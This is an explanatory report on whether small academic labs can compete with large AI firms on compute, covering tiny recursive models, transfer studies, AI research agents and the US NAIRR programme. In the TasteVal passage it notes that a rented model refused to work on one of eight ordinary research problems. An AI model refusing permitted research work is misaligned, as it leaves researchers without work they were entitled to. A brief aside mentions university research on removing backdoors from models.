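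### A tiny model for puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, is a better example of research on a small budget. Jolicoeur-Martineau, the paper's sole author, works at a Samsung lab in Montreal, so it's not a university project, but the academic institute Mila and a Canadian public research network provided some of the compute.

The model has about seven million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes. It keeps two sets of numbers, one for its current answer and one for intermediate reasoning. A two-layer network updates the reasoning several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. On ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, the model scored 44.6% on the first version and 7.8% on the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had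 scored 37.0% and 4.9%. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 GPUs, which would cost roughly $700 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

The work won first prize for papers in the ARC Prize 2025 competition, but large models soon scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% when additional software made it check and revise its answers. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted a verified score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Jolicoeur-Martineau used the public puzzles, while the official scores for large models come from a restricted set, but that difference can't account for a gap of almost 90 points.

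It's also unclear whether the tiny model is a general method in Sutton's sense. On Sudokus, doubling the number of layers cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%, even though Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced the number of repetitions to keep the computation similar. This is probably because the larger network memorised its small training set. Nobody has shown that the approach keeps improving with much more compute and data. Other small groups have been able to build on it, however. At Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda simplified the design and gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and half a point on ARC-AGI-2 (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026).

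### Most proposed improvements do not carry over

One argument for the claim is that small experiments often mislead. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which Raffel co-wrote, tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase at Google, using a model with 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementations were correct. However, the researchers kept the training settings fixed, which may have understated the benefit of methods that need different settings.

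Narang and colleagues did not compare how often methods from small labs and from companies fail, so their result does not show that small labs are worse at developing them. Several of the changes that failed came from Google, while RMSNorm, which was developed by academics in Britain, improved both quality and speed. But a large firm can afford to test dozens of ideas and keep the few that work, whereas a small lab may spend a year on one that fails.

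Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained 20 versions of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, including an unmodified one for comparison. Only two changes brought gains that passed a strict statistical test, and one of them failed to train at three billion parameters. Another version had a loss only 2.4% higher than the unmodified model's, but its accuracy on a set of standard tests was 16 percentage points lower. A lab that compares methods by loss alone can therefore badly misjudge them.

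Some universities could run such checks, however. Each of the smaller runs took about 16 hours on eight accelerator chips, so a group with one eight-chip machine could train all 20 versions in about two weeks. It couldn't check whether the best versions still work in a model hundreds of times larger.

### Large firms can adopt what small labs publish

If a small lab finds a method that works, a large firm can use it too. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy "almost immediately" any improvement that DeepSeek published. Their main example is multi-head latent attention, which cuts by about 93% the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation. A DeepSeek team took several months to develop it. Barnett estimates that the development used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of compute, or about a year and a half on eight H100s at 40% of their rated speed. A rival that reads DeepSeek's paper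 avoids most of that work.

A large rival may also gain more from a new method than its inventors do, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements help large training runs most. To match that gain, the inventors would need a comparable data centre, which takes a year or more to build even with unlimited money, and large firms would have adopted the method long before it was finished.

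A small lab therefore can't expect a published method to give it a lasting lead in building the strongest system. But if it wants others to adopt its ideas, being copied by Meta or Google is a success. The greater difficulty is that the leading companies publish less in return, so academics may spend time rediscovering what those companies already know.

### AI systems that do research

The newest argument for the claim is that AI can now do some of the research itself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting pre-training data, to test how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them on one H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt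 at each problem as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert, so it would typically need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Results varied widely between problems, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

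Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions, so the test provides little evidence about who will come up with the next Transformer.

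The result is partly good news for small labs. Many academics have roughly a single H100, and a rented model that more than doubles what they can learn from it costs less than a few hours of an expert's time. But a firm with a thousand times as many GPUs can apply the same model to all of them. Renters also depend on the provider's rules. Opus 5.5, for example, refused to work on one of the eight problems. Anthropic and OpenAI also have models far more powerful than the public ones that small labs can rent, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026).

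## What public compute programmes can and cannot change

Governments can narrow the compute divide by paying for shared computers. In the United States, the main effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. NAIRR gives researchers time on computers that universities, federal laboratories and companies already run, along with data, software and access to commercial models, but it does not train models itself.

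### How a researcher gets compute

An applicant to the NAIRR Pilot writes a proposal of less than three pages that explains the research goal, the team's experience and how the requested GPU-hours were calculated. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and may change the amount or type of hardware. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants hear the result within three months, wait up to three more weeks for access, and have a year to use the time. They must make their research products public.

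Only US-based organisations can apply to the NAIRR programme. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits and public agencies as eligible, but start-ups and small businesses only if they have federal grants. Many small labs therefore don't qualify, and Sutton's Oak Lab wouldn't either, because it is in Toronto. The programme gives priority to AI for scientific discovery, the interpretability and security of models, and open-source tools and methods.

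### From the task force to the operations centre

A federal task force began planning NAIRR in 2020 and published its implementation plan in January 2023. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes the plan's warning of an "access divide" that limits who can work in AI and which ideas they pursue. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, likewise describes NAIRR as a way to bridge a gap in access. When NSF announced the operations centre and the regional hubs, described below, it also argued from unequal access and did not mention Sutton. This argument doesn't depend on the Bitter Lesson, because a biologist who can't afford to run a model is at a disadvantage whether or not general methods win in the long run.

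In October 2023, President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and it opened in January 2024. President Trump later revoked the order, but the pilot continued, an NSF spokesman told FedScoop. By April 2025, it had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). NSF now counts over 800 research projects.

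Those figures don't measure unmet demand. Some of the other 250 requests may have been weak or still under review, and an approved project may have received less than it asked for. Canada publishes a better measure. In its 2025 competition for national research computing, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 84% of the ordinary computing researchers requested but only 31% of the GPU capacity.

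In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. They will build a single portal, coordinate the providers and train users. The award is $35 million over five years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the strategy as integrating existing capabilities rather than building isolated ones. The centre should therefore make public compute easier to use without adding much capacity.

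Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. Members first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would make it permanent, in July 2023. The current House bill had passed the full science committee by June 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Four senators from both parties reintroduced a Senate version in April, but AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) records no further action on it. If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce new ones.

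Passing the act would not guarantee new money. MeriTalk reported that under the House bill, federal agencies and companies would donate the resources and Congress would appropriate nothing extra. NSF's budget is also uncertain. NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, but Trump asked for about $4 billion for 2027 and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026).

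### How far the hardware goes

CSET estimated that the computers in the original pilot had a combined speed equal to about 5,000 H100s. Researchers could use less than this because most of the machines also served other sciences, and because one supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024. CSET put the compute set aside for AI projects at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4.

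The pilot now has newer chips. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 include 1,360 GPUs of the H100's generation, along with several hundred A100s and older models. Running for a year at 40% of their rated speed, the 1,360 GPUs would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. CSET's figures imply that training GPT-4, released in 2023 and now several generations old, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Even with no other users, these chips would need more than a year to match that.

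The same hardware is much more useful for developing methods. Dividing the 1,360 GPUs into groups of eight could give 170 labs roughly the machine that, by Barnett's estimates, was enough for about half of the catalogued innovations. Voltage Park, a cloud company, also promised to donate one million H100 hours, according to NSF, which would be enough to run another 14 such machines for a year. But if the median innovation in 2028 takes hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s, as Barnett's trend implies, the pilot's newest chips could support only one such project at a time.

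The Texas centre is building a larger machine, a $457 million computing facility for all the sciences. In April 2025, NSF expected it to open in fiscal year 2027. Antypas also reported that the largest projects may need consortia of several institutions that pool their resources.

### Regional hubs and university consortia

NSF adopted the idea of pooling at the end of July 2026, when it called for proposals for a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The programme will initially support up to ten hubs, each a coalition of universities with state governments, companies or charities. The first proposals were due on 4 November.

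The average is $10 million per hub, spread over five years. Companies rarely disclose what a frontier training run costs, but we can estimate it roughly. Training GPT-4 would take about 15 million H100-hours at 40% of the chips' rated speed, or $37 million at $2.50 an hour. If the largest developers have since raised their spending 2.9-fold a year (the rate used in the earlier worked example), a frontier run in 2026 costs around $900 million. That would fund about 90 hubs. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but one run would still cost as much as dozens of hubs.

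The $10 million won't buy any GPUs, either. NSF's *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) leaves each consortium to find the money for computers, data and software, while NSF pays for coordination, technical staff and training. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in NSF's announcement that regional partners would together reach a scale "no federal program" could achieve alone. How much compute the programme adds therefore depends on what others contribute, and regions with rich universities or generous state governments are likely to raise the most.

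There is a good case for sharing at this level, though. CASC's *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), from a coalition of academic computing centres, points out that a single university may be unable to justify a secure facility for regulated data, while a consortium of dozens of universities could keep one in use.

Some universities have already formed consortia. *UM Joins Regional Universities to Create Mid-South AI Consortium* (University of Mississippi, 2026) reports that four institutions in Mississippi, Arkansas and Tennessee formed one for applied AI in April 2026. In October, fifteen universities in ten states, including Texas at Austin, Vanderbilt and Kentucky, founded the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Its members have already invested about $1 billion in this area, according to Albertson's *U of A Joins Consortium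 to Power Computing and Research* (2026). That is about the price of one frontier training run on the estimate above, but the 15 institutions have already spent it separately, so they cannot put it into one shared machine.

Britain and the EU have similar programmes. The UK's AI Research Resource relies on a few large machines. The biggest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, four times as many as the NAIRR systems listed above combined. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) sets out a roadmap for allocating such machines fairly and efficiently. Like the American hubs, the EU's AI factories combine computing with training and technical support, but the EU and national governments also pay for the supercomputers. The EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. They serve start-ups and small companies as well as researchers,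 so their purpose is more commercial than NAIRR's.

### What supporters expect from public compute

Few supporters of NAIRR claim that it will let universities build the strongest systems. In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Larry Klosowski (2026) accepts that companies have the resources for that, but argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward, and can test whether a model works outside the setting where its developers built it.

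Some pilot projects do this kind of independent testing. Antypas's examples include a University of Washington study of how to remove backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and a University of Utah study of whether compressed language models stay accurate and robust. NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service that lets scientists examine and alter the internal workings of trillion-parameter models, which few university labs could run on their own hardware.

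This scrutiny is less independent if the companies under study supply the resources. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide model access through the pilot, and every provider has a representative on the matching committee. As a partial safeguard, applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the non-government partners. But researchers who need to test a company's closed model still depend on that company's permission.

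The second argument concerns research that companies may not prioritise, which CSET expects NAIRR to support. Another pilot project, at Iowa State University, trains models to recognise crop pests and diseases. Public money can also keep models open. NSF says it put $75 million and Nvidia $77 million into open models for science. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3.1 Think, leads the project. Its $152 million budget is larger than the total NSF will give all ten hubs. The project is probably a better way to produce a strong open model, though the hubs are better for reaching many institutions.

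Supporters also want to train more people. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) calls for partnerships between universities and industry to build a long-term workforce, and warns against letting AI resources consolidate in a few companies. It calls NAIRR a critical first step but "only" a starting point.

### Objections and replies

Public compute can't match the frontier. CSET concluded that the NAIRR pilot had only a fraction of the compute industry used to train large models, and the gap has grown since. No plausible increase in NSF's budget would close it, because a $900 million training run would take more than a tenth of the agency's annual spending on all the sciences. But this counts against NAIRR only if the goal is to build the strongest system. Testing a model or developing a new method usually takes far less compute.

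Other critics worry about who profits. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, warned in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that a national research resource built on the big technology companies' infrastructure would extend their power instead of providing an alternative. So far the pilot's private partners have mostly donated resources. Antypas strongly defends the partnership because it offers researchers a wider range of resources and expertise than a purely public programme could. The pilot also includes chips from smaller suppliers, such as Cerebras and SambaNova.

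Whittaker's concern about dependence is harder to answer. Donors can withdraw, and by January 2026 the pilot listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". The House version of the CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR rely on donations permanently. Public money also goes to Nvidia, the dominant chip maker, which made all 1,360 of the newest GPUs. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to support participants in the hubs programme, and all four sell the kind of hardware the hubs will need.

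The third objection is that universities lack more than compute. In 2011, roughly 41% of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada took jobs in industry and roughly 41% in academia. By 2022, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford HAI. NAIRR may help keep researchers who would otherwise leave for better hardware, but it can't match a company's salaries, and a one-year allocation is a weak substitute for permanent access.

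The hubs come closer to addressing this problem, because NSF will pay for the system administrators and software engineers whom universities rarely employ. But the sums are small. At $200,000 a year each, including overheads, $10 million would pay for ten people for five years and leave nothing for training. NSF also doesn't regard every departure as a loss, since it wants student jobs at the hubs to create "a pipeline of expertise from universities into industry". That serves the economy and the students, but it doesn't help professors keep their engineers.

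### What the pilot projects have produced

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents the results mainly through examples. In one, researchers are using the pilot and a dataset of more than 134 million images to train and evaluate a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases. NSF says the access allowed many teams to do research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible.

Examples like this show that researchers used the compute to make something, but not how much of the work would have happened anyway. The pilot selects teams for their experience, their readiness and the feasibility of their plans, so its projects should do better than average even if the compute makes no difference. Some of these teams might have found GPUs elsewhere or answered a similar question with a smaller model. NSF's claim is most believable for the largest projects, which few universities could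 have paid for themselves.

NSF could create a useful comparison group by following applicants who narrowly missed an award and comparing their publications, software and careers with those of applicants who narrowly won one. The hundreds of requests that the pilot did not approve may include enough close cases for this. Antypas has said that a full NAIRR will need to track results over the long term, and the hubs programme's measures of success include "scientific output attributable to" a hub's resources. Counting papers with a hub in their acknowledgements would not be enough to show that the work is attributable to those resources.
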